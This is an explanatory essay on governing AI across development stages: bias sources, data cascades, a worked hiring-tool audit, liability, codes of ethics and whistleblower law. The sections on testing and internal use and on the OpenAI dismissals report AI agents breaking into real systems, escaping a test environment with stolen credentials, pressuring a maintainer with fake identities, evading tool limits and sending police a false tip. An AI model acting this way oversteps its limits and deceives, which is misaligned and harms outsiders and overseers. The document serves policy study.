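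Data collection adds two more sources, representation bias and measurement bias. Representation bias means that the examples include too few of the people or situations that the system will meet. About 45 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Systems trained on it were worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even a representative sample can cause this problem, because a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population also makes up 5 per cent of the examples, which may be too few to learn from. Measurement bias arises when developers use something they can count in place of what they care about, such as arrests in place of crimes, or prescribed painkillers in place of a patient's pain. The hiring tool described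 earlier uses whether recruiters hired someone in place of whether that person was good at the job.

During training, aggregation bias arises when developers fit a single model to groups that need different ones. Men and women with the same illness may have different symptoms, for example, and one model for both may suit neither. Learning bias, the source that the 2021 version added, comes from technical choices that make a model's performance more uneven across cases. An engineer who compresses a model to make it cheaper to run may reduce its accuracy only slightly overall but much more on rare cases.

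Evaluation bias arises when a system is tested on people unlike those it will be used on, or when the test measures the wrong thing. A provider that tests its hiring tool only on applications to city-centre supermarkets will learn little about how it ranks rural applicants. Deployment bias comes last, when people use or interpret a system in ways its developers did not plan for. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a judge who interprets a defendant's risk score in an unexpected way.

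The framework shows where bias can enter and why a remedy that works at one stage fails at another, but not how often each kind of bias occurs. Its categories overlap, and it leaves out other dangers, such as criminals using a system that works as intended.

### Data problems that surface late

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on the frequency of "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes a series of worsening effects later on and leaves the team with technical debt, meaning earlier work that it will have to repair. The Google researchers interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked in high-stakes fields such as cancer detection and loan allocation.

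Sambasivan and colleagues found that 49 of 53 practitioners (92 per cent) had been through at least one data cascade, and 24 (45.3 per cent) had been through two or more in a single project. Cascades began early, when teams were defining and collecting data, and were hard to see. The study also found that data was the least valued part of the work, which helps to explain why nobody caught the problems at the start.

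The 92 per cent figure comes from practitioners describing their own experience in fields where good data is often hard to get, so it is not an estimate for AI projects in general. A cascade may also cost a company money without hurting anyone. But the study supports the claim that faults can begin at one stage and become visible at another, when different people may be in charge.

### What a test at release can detect

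Suppose the provider tests its hiring tool just before release on 200 past applications, 80 from women and 120 from men. An application passes if it scores above a cut-off. In this test, 24 of the women's applications and 60 of the men's pass.

Pass rate for women: 24/80 = 0.30

Pass rate for men: 60/120 = 0.50

Impact ratio: 0.30/0.50 = 0.60

The impact ratio, which New York City's law on hiring tools also uses, is one group's pass rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so 1.00 means equal rates. Here women pass at three-fifths of the men's rate. At the men's rate, 40 women would have passed, 16 more than did. Luck is a poor explanation, because if the tool were equally likely to pass women and men, a gap this wide would appear in only about one test in 200.

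An auditor can calculate all this without seeing the training data or speaking to an engineer, which is an advantage of testing at release. But the ratio does not show what caused the gap. Suppose half of each group could do the job well. Past recruiters hired every capable man but rejected capable women who had taken a career break, and the tool has learned to copy their decisions perfectly.

| | Women | Men |
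|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 | 120 |
| Capable of the job | 40 | 60 |
| Hired by past recruiters | 24 | 60 |
| Passed by the tool | 24 | 60 |

If the provider checks the tool against the recruiters' decisions, it finds no errors for either sex. Compared with the applicants' real ability, the tool wrongly rejects 16 of 40 capable women and no capable men. But nobody has the figures for real ability, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. The final test therefore uses the same biased label that was chosen at the start.

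A regulator might require an impact ratio of 1.00. If the law allowed separate cut-offs, the provider could comply by lowering the one for women until 40 of them pass. But the tool would still rank women as the old recruiters did. The 16 additional women who pass could all have unbroken careers and be unable to do the job, while the 16 capable women who took a career break are still rejected.

The test also does not cover how recruiters will use the ranking. If they read only the top twenty of these 200 applications, and those come from three women and seventeen men, the ratio of women's to men's rates of being read is (3/80)/(17/120), or about 0.26.

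A single inspection at release could address part of this problem. The inspector could ask the provider how it chose the label and whom the files leave out, and refuse approval if the answers were poor. This might work as well as a series of inspections and cost less. The provider would still need a duty to keep records at the data stage, though perhaps no inspector would be needed there. The inspector at release would also have to be willing to send a finished product back for retraining while customers were waiting for it.

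### Harm during testing and internal use

Rules that begin at release also rest on the assumption that an AI system cannot do much to outsiders before then. That is a fairly safe assumption for a hiring tool, which sits on the provider's computers until someone buys it, but less so for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and may have internet access.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked seven models to find protected data in simulated computer networks. AISI left the internet connection on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to see everything the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two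 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice unusual traffic until 28 July, when it shut down the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm and attributed part of the behaviour to its own choices. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

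In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later repeated the scenario in a simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

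iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic was already offering Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work at the time, though not in the configuration that AISI tested. Other incidents are clearer examples of harm before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into systems belonging to three organisations, and that one of the models was an internal research model not intended for general release. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search, of about 141,000 test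 transcripts, had missed it.

Models that are already on sale can also affect outsiders when their developer uses them internally. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

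On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a made-up sighting through a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The message went to spam. Anthropic discovered the tip in its own logs only on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable, and Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked.

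Anthropic judged the effects of the four kinds of action to be minimal, and the more alarming attempts in AISI's test failed. The main safeguard in that test was the maintainer's suspicion. The ordinary law on breaking into computers or misleading the police applies even before a product is launched. But a law about AI products on the market would have required nothing of AISI when it left the internet connection on, or of Anthropic when it wrote the instructions for Haiku.

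### Acting early or late

Moving the checkpoint earlier creates a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a new technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. By the time they know enough to want a change, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

At the start of the project, the provider of the hiring tool can change its definition of a good applicant in an afternoon. Five years later, forty employers may have built their recruitment around the scores, and the same change would require the provider to retrain the model and explain to each employer why last year's rankings were wrong. A check at release faces both halves of the dilemma, because the provider has already spent most of its money and nobody has yet watched a recruiter use the tool.

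Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct, since better forecasting would not help much. Governance at several stages can follow that advice by setting light requirements early, such as a record of the data and a way to withdraw the system, and leaving stricter ones until people have seen the system in use. The dilemma is also a reason for caution about detailed rules at the design stage. A legislature that specifies how to build a new technology may specify the wrong thing, and laws, like technologies, become hard to change once they are established.

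This is more serious when the technology is new. By the time a tenth company builds a hiring tool, regulators can learn about biased labels from the other nine. There is less experience with the most capable general models, and it goes out of date quickly, as AISI found when it gave Mythos 5 the same freedom that earlier models had not abused.

### Governing models or governing uses

Many AI products now run on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The model inside a hiring tool, for example, may also draft letters and write software. This has led to a dispute about whether the law should govern models or how they are used.

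*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argues for governing the most capable models because dangerous abilities can appear in them unexpectedly, safeguards are hard to maintain once the models are in use, and copies can spread beyond anyone's control. Only a few companies can afford to train such models, but very many people use them, so one repair by the developer can protect everybody. The businesses that buy AI often can't make that repair or even know they need it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why they may not know. Suppliers keep what they know confidential or fail to notice the risks they create, and other risks come from the way components interact and don't appear until the system is in use. The break-ins during testing also support governing the models themselves, since there was no customer or commercial use for a law to govern.

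On the other side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. If someone asks a model for a polite business email, the request doesn't show whether they plan to attach malware. Similarly, the impact ratio of 0.60 in the hiring example results from the label, the cut-off and the people who applied, so inspecting an underlying language model would not reveal it. Rules about uses can also draw on agencies that already understand employment or medicine. Rules about models need a threshold for which models they cover, such as the amount of computing power used in training, which is only a rough measure of danger.

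The two sides mostly have different harms in mind. A model that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous in many settings, so its developer is the obvious party to regulate. Discrimination in hiring depends on the setting, and a rule for the model's developer would do little to prevent it. Neither kind of rule deals well with risks that arise from combining components, which are visible only in use but may need to be fixed at an earlier stage of development. Governing both models and uses would address more of these harms, but companies that both develop and use models would face two sets of rules.

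### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government. The problem is that so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, inadequate testing and misplaced confidence in the software all contributed, and no single person's mistake accounted for the injuries. Nissenbaum also noticed that people excuse themselves by treating software bugs as inevitable or by blaming the computer.

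AI development usually involves even more people. For safety-critical AI such as self-driving cars, *What's my role?* (2024) lists developers, engineers, suppliers of data and components, project managers, operators, investors and regulators among those involved. Gathering the training data alone may involve several organisations.

In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia about where they thought ethical responsibility lay. Seven worked in universities, seven in the public sector and seven in private companies, on products ranging from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. All of them considered ethics an important part of their work and saw responsibility for it as widely shared.

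Clients and senior executives, who had more power than practitioners, set the goals, often without understanding the systems built to meet them. A private-sector practitioner said that data scientists are told to maximise profit, clicks or sign-ups "with no moral framework or support behind that", and do so. One public-sector practitioner described an organisation's first concern as "is this legal?" and called the ethical question nebulous. Another practitioner trusted their employer's ethical motto, an acronym, but couldn't remember what its letters stood for.

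Practitioners kept some responsibility because clients rarely told them how to do the work. One said that accountability never came up in discussions with clients, who did not know enough to raise it. Another admitted to settling for a quick improvement because there was only an afternoon to spare. After handing over the system, practitioners passed responsibility on again, to its users and even to the machine. One compared the work to making guns for an army, saying "you just did your job and you made the tool".

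Orr and Davis conclude that authority over a system and the knowledge needed to direct it often belong to different people. Defenders of multi-scalar governance make a similar claim. But the interviewees were volunteers, and the study included none of the clients, legislators or users they held responsible. People also have a reason to play down their own control when discussing blame. If clients cannot follow the technical choices, practitioners make those choices more or less alone, which gives them considerable control. The study is therefore better evidence that knowledge is divided than that engineers are powerless.

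In earlier interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers similarly wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility with their users. They thought about responsibility mostly in terms of contracts, customers and the law. One respondent, who worked on healthcare AI, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users, and the study suggests that the prospect of physical injury makes responsibility more personal. Engineers who build a hiring tool have no such prompt to feel responsible, since they never meet the people it rejects.

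### AI supply chains

Developers assemble modern software from parts that other people made, which encourages this division. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects, and found that many thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were for someone earlier or later in the chain to answer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the study as showing that people took responsibility for the components they directly controlled and could overlook harm elsewhere.

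Dividing a program into modules is good engineering practice because it lets someone work on one part without understanding the rest. An engineer who writes a tool for reading CVs can test that it extracts dates correctly. The engineer may not know that another company will use those dates to calculate gaps in employment, or that a third will train a model to penalise the gaps. The finished product can discriminate even if each part works as its maker promised.

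Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues (2023) call such arrangements algorithmic supply chains, in which several parties contribute to making, running and using an AI system. Responsibility in these chains depends on commercial and political conditions as well as on design. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), few standards govern record-keeping across the chain, so someone who is harmed may be unable to find where the failure happened or who could repair it. Everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else, which the paper calls a "nobody's fault" environment.

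### Whether shared responsibility calls for shared duties

The law does not have to regulate everyone who contributes to a harm, and a serious objection to trying is that nobody would end up accountable. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which accountability for AI breaks down. In one, several roles, teams or levels of an organisation share responsibility in a way that leaves nobody answerable for a bad outcome. A law requiring everybody connected with the hiring tool to "ensure fairness" could easily have this effect, with the engineer relying on the tester, the tester on the auditor, and the auditor on the engineer.

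Invented figures illustrate how much this could matter. One careful inspector who finds 60 per cent of faults misses 40 per cent. Three equally careful, independent inspectors miss only 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. If each is less careful because of the other two and finds only 15 per cent, together they miss 0.85³, or about 61 per cent, which is worse than the single inspector. The three do better than one only if each finds more than about 26 per cent. They also have to look for different things, because if all three compare the hiring tool with the recruiters' past decisions, all will miss the biased label, however careful they are.

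One alternative is to make a single party liable for everything and let it sort out the rest by contract. International nuclear treaties, for example, hold a plant's operator liable for an accident even when a supplier's defective part caused it. A supermarket liable for any discrimination by its hiring tool would have a strong reason to demand evidence from the provider. This approach is simple, and victims know whom to sue. But it relies on the liable party having enough bargaining power to get that evidence, which a small shop buying software from a large company lacks. Compensation also comes too late where the harm is irreversible.

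Defenders of shared regulation reply that duties can differ between parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For the hiring tool, control and knowledge might be divided as follows.

| Stage | Who can change the outcome | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Provider's product manager, and the supermarket that pays for the tool | How rejected applicants would have performed |
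| Data | Supermarket, which holds the files, and the data scientist who selects from them | Why past recruiters decided as they did |
| Training | Provider's engineers, or the developer of the model they build on | Who will apply for future jobs |
| Evaluation | Provider's testers and any outside testing company | How recruiters will read the ranking |
| Release | Provider's senior managers | Faults that engineers noticed but did not report |
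| Use and monitoring | Supermarket and its recruiters | What the model learned, and from which files |
| Retirement | Provider and supermarket | Where copies of old scores remain in use |

A duty based on this table would name a person or company and something they can do. If the data scientist must record whom the files leave out, an inspector can check whether the record exists without first deciding who caused the discrimination. Duties can also separate conflicting interests. *What's my role?* credits Thompson with proposing that conflicting responsibilities go to different bodies and that additional bodies provide oversight. Someone other than the manager who wants to launch the tool would then decide whether the tests were good enough.

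American regulators have already held a company responsible based on what it controlled. The Federal Communications Commission fined the telephone company Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting automated calls to voters that imitated President Joe Biden's voice, a case mentioned in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. Lingo controlled the network that carried the calls, though it had not written the message or generated the voice.

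The reply works less well where control is shared or unclear. The provider and the supermarket chose the biased label together, and each could say the other made the final decision. A large developer could also use contracts to shift duties onto customers who have little control. Some faults arise only when individually harmless parts interact, so nobody controls them at any one stage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* addresses these gaps by keeping the regulated user primarily responsible, while giving further duties to developers and others who shape the risk. The supermarket would then be responsible for whatever those other duties failed to cover.

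## Reaching individual practitioners

Governance at the smallest scale acts on individual practitioners. In the hiring example, the data scientist must record whom the files leave out, and the engineer must check whether postcodes stand in for ethnicity. Whether they do so depends partly on what they know and care about, and codes of ethics and training try to change both. It also depends on how much authority they have in the company and what happens to them if they object. Licences, named duties and whistleblower laws address those conditions.

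### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018. According to Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, the revision replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" because the code offers guidance to aspire to. The principles apply to everyone who works in computing, including non-members. But the ACM's heaviest sanction is expulsion, which doesn't affect programmers who never joined.

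Even without sanctions, a code might alert engineers to a problem they would have missed, or give them a reason to refuse an order. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether showing people the code changes what they say they would do. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a fictional company as a lead developer. A random half were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the rest were told that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 scenarios, most of them drawn from dilemmas programmers had posted online.

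The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled Volkswagen's Dieselgate scandal, in which software kept a car's emissions within legal limits only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 (43 per cent) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38 per cent).

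With groups this small, the margin of error on that five-point gap is about 19 points either way. The code might have reduced the share of willing professionals by as much as 13 points without the experiment detecting it. The result is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. The comparison group had also heard that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment measured only the code's additional effect. Participants also had no manager or deadline. A code might help more in a real dispute, because an engineer could point to it, or less, because the pressure to comply would be greater.

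McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies, outside software, in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others that found no effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses their experiment, among other studies, to argue that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. One reason may be that codes are vague. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, notes that they often lack guidance people can act on. Another reason may be that few people know the codes. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the experiment knew that the ACM had one.

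None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate afterwards had agreed to write the test-evading software, but 12 of the other 44 had. The students were not randomly assigned to these groups, and those who follow the news may also be more cautious. Still, the difference suggests that real cases might teach engineers more than a list of principles does.

### Training, staff and time

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, published by Wesley Deng and eight colleagues in August 2026, reviews much of the research on people who build AI. They searched databases in computing and other fields, followed citations, and kept 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners that had appeared by August 2025. The studies most often used interviews (106), followed by surveys (28) and workshops (26). They concern "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, safety, privacy,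 transparency and similar aims.

Practitioners seem to have become much more aware of issues such as fairness and explainability. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of these issues as relevant to their work, and some believed their work didn't raise them. Later studies mostly describe people who can explain why the issues matter. Many of these comparisons are between different samples, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

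Companies have also created specialist jobs. In the early studies, a developer might discover a bias by chance or start an informal check after a "water cooler" conversation, and some firms told staff to concentrate on avoiding public embarrassment. Since 2023, researchers have more often found established procedures for fairness testing and people whose job is to run them. A few companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

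Practitioners' knowledge has not kept up with their awareness. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. In one study, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. This would not fix the hiring tool, because career breaks would still give the model much of the information it had learned to penalise. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to defend their model. General lectures on ethics would probably not prevent these mistakes, because they come from gaps in technical knowledge.

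More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building and launching products. Practitioners described severe staff shortages, budgets that other teams controlled, and burnout. Start-ups had even less capacity for it than large companies. Some practitioners knew how to test more thoroughly but had time for only a superficial test, so training alone would not have helped them much.

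Many available tools also suit the wrong stage of development. More than 100 studies found guidance too abstract for daily work, and many noted that tools concentrate on a model's outputs. An engineer can download software that compares pass rates in a finished ranking, but will find less help with choosing a target, selecting data or supervising the people who label it. Testing outputs would come too late to affect the choice of the hiring tool's biased label. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed something for a particular stage, field or type of system. In one, researchers worked with ten practitioners to design Farsight, a tool that helps people identify possible harms while building a prototype on a language model.

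The studies recommend university courses, mentoring and repeated training for each role. Only two ran controlled experiments, so hardly any tested whether such measures make products safer or fairer. Most relied on practitioners' self-reports, and people who volunteer for an interview on responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the people studied were Western. They put the share of studies with American participants at about 80 per cent in one passage and 38 per cent in another. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Few studies examined generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside the companies that train the most capable models. Five of the nine authors work for Microsoft, which makes one of the fairness toolkits that the studies discuss. This is a reason for some caution about the progress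 they report, although they describe the industry's failings at greater length than its progress.

Better-informed practitioners might still not make the choices the public wants. One reviewed study compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans and found that practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public was more likely to put safety and privacy first. Governance that relied on engineers' consciences would give considerable weight to their priorities.

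### Professional licensing

Licensing gives a code of ethics some force, because a licensing board can revoke the licence of someone who breaks the code. A licence can also help its holder resist pressure to act unethically. A structural engineer pressed to approve an unsafe bridge can reply that signing would end their career, and that any licensed replacement would face the same risk.

Attempts to license software engineers have had little success. Texas began licensing them in 1998. The ACM opposed licensing, arguing that nobody yet knew enough about making reliable software for a licence to guarantee it. The council that sets American engineering examinations introduced a software exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few programmers needed the qualification, since most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products.

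Licensing has a discouraging record in other occupations too. A White House report, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that most research did not show licensing to improve quality, while many studies showed that it raised prices. Most of the occupations studied, such as hairdressing, have little in common with AI development, where a mistake can affect millions of people. But AI developers would also be hard to license, because any syllabus would soon be out of date, teams often span several countries, and it is unclear whether the people who label data or write instructions for a model would need a licence. Instead of testing every programmer, a narrower scheme might license only those who approve high-risk systems for release, but it would depend on companies giving them real power to refuse.

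### Named duties and the authority to carry them out

A named duty gives a task to the holder of a particular job, so that colleagues cannot each leave it to someone else. One model is European data protection law, which requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer who reports to the highest level of management, and forbids them to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

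Many AI ethics specialists lack the authority to get problems fixed. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. The interviewees worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies and included engineers, product managers and researchers. They could usually measure a problem but had much less say over whether anyone fixed it. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a product team's plans, but fixing it may delay a launch or make a feature less attractive.

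One applied scientist joined a major project three months before release and was told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think", although the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Elsewhere in the study, a participant described adding a fairness measure to the system a company used to compare versions of its products. Engineers then saw the measure beside the business figures, but the participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

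Some companies had gone further and required every product team to pass an ethics review along with its privacy and security reviews. At one of them, the review was optional at first, and staff had to ask each team to take part until senior managers made it compulsory. Compulsory reviews gave the specialists more influence, though product managers still made the final decision. Several specialists thought product managers should have the final say, because they saw their own job as supplying information and did not feel qualified to weigh it against a product's benefits.

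The study's title refers to the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Specialists made the most progress when they could present a change as a response to regulation, a matter of product quality or a way out of a crisis. Companies rarely gave priority to anything else. The specialists' jobs were also insecure. Several lost theirs shortly before or after the interviews, and one said that a senior specialist's work had passed to a volunteer.

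Ahlawat and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and did not interview the product teams, who might have described the same disputes differently. Other evidence supports their findings, however. In *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners from ten organisations and found that both top-down and bottom-up company structures burdened particular roles in ways that kept people from acting on their values. A named duty is therefore likely to work only if its holder can delay a release or take the matter to someone who can.

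### Protection for people who report danger

Employees often learn about a danger long before a regulator does. According to McNamara and colleagues, engineers at Volkswagen raised objections to the emissions software with their managers but did not go to the authorities. The scandal had cost the company about $30 billion by the time of their paper, and one estimate put early deaths in the United States at 59.

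Employees who report wrongdoing can lose their jobs. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change sharply. Employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money that the government recovers. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that a reward can encourage people to report fraud when legal protection alone does not.

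Whistleblower laws traditionally cover reports of illegal conduct, which is a problem in AI because a dangerous practice may be legal. Current and former employees of leading AI companies made that point in a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which appears in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. In August 2024, the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* warned California's leaders that AI companies might create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks or of helping people make biological weapons. The letter was about SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that included whistleblower protection. The governor vetoed it but signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

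The main protections differ in whom they cover, what those people may report, and to whom.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Employees of developers of the most capable models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate |
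| EU whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer or public authorities, and in some cases the public |
| US federal statutes | Varies by statute | Mainly breaches of particular laws, such as those on securities fraud | Varies by statute |

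SB 53 is unusual in protecting reports about conduct that may be legal, but the conduct must pose a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. The act does not help an engineer who wants to report bias in a hiring tool they built. That engineer would have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, including discrimination law.

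The European directive covers more people and requires the employer to prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. A whistleblower may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But the report must concern a breach, so an employee who believes a compliant model is dangerous may have less protection under the AI Act than a colleague in California.

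US federal law protects AI employees who report a problem only if a statute covers that kind of complaint. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger doesn't involve breaking the law. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

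### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard these cases can be to judge. In July, several of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

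OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not say publicly what information was involved.

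The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without giving further detail, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. OpenAI replied in an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

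Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have shared something that company policy protected, believing that safety required it. Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a genuine breach or used a minor one as an excuse. No public measure shows whether other employees have become quieter. But the case shows that anyone whose job involves outside evaluators is in a difficult position, because the employer writes the confidentiality rules, investigates alleged breaches and holds most of the evidence.

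California's law might not resolve such a dispute. It protects safety researchers, but its list of recipients for protected reports does not include private evaluators such as METR. A researcher fired after warning METR would have to show that the firing was a response to a protected report, such as one to a manager. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list, but they would need to preserve some confidentiality, since details of a security flaw or of a model's ability to break into networks could help an attacker.

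### When AI agents write the code

These measures assume that a person does the work. At the leading laboratories, AI agents now write most of the code. An agent has no licence or career to lose, and whistleblower laws do not apply to it. The practitioners are the people who give agents their tasks, decide what they can access, and approve the results. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, the human decisions that mattered were how to word its instructions and whether to connect it to live websites.

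Duties that once fell on the author of a piece of code therefore have to move to these people, most obviously when they approve it. But suppose an engineer can carefully review 300 lines an hour, and agents submit 6,000 lines a day. Reviewing a day's code properly would take 20 hours, so a rule that the engineer must sign for every line would produce signatures and very little checking. It would make more sense to require careful human approval for a short list of decisions, such as giving an agent internet access or changing the data that a model learns from, and to leave routine code to automated tests.

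Codes of conduct are easier to test on agents than on people. A company can put a code in an agent's instructions and run the same scenario thousands of times with and without it, which would give far more precise results than McNamara's 168 volunteers could. The scenarios would have to record what the agent does as well as how it answers questions, because Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its conduct.

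Automation may also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. At Volkswagen, several engineers had to know about the emissions software to build it, and some objected. A manager with a team of AI agents might need to tell almost nobody. Agents leave detailed logs, which can be better evidence than an engineer's memory, but someone outside the manager's control must be entitled to read them.

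### Blame and power

Critics fear that regulating individual practitioners will shift blame onto employees with little power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her examples, people close to an automated system take the blame for failures they could barely influence. An engineer who must sign off on code that nobody had time to read would be in a similar position.

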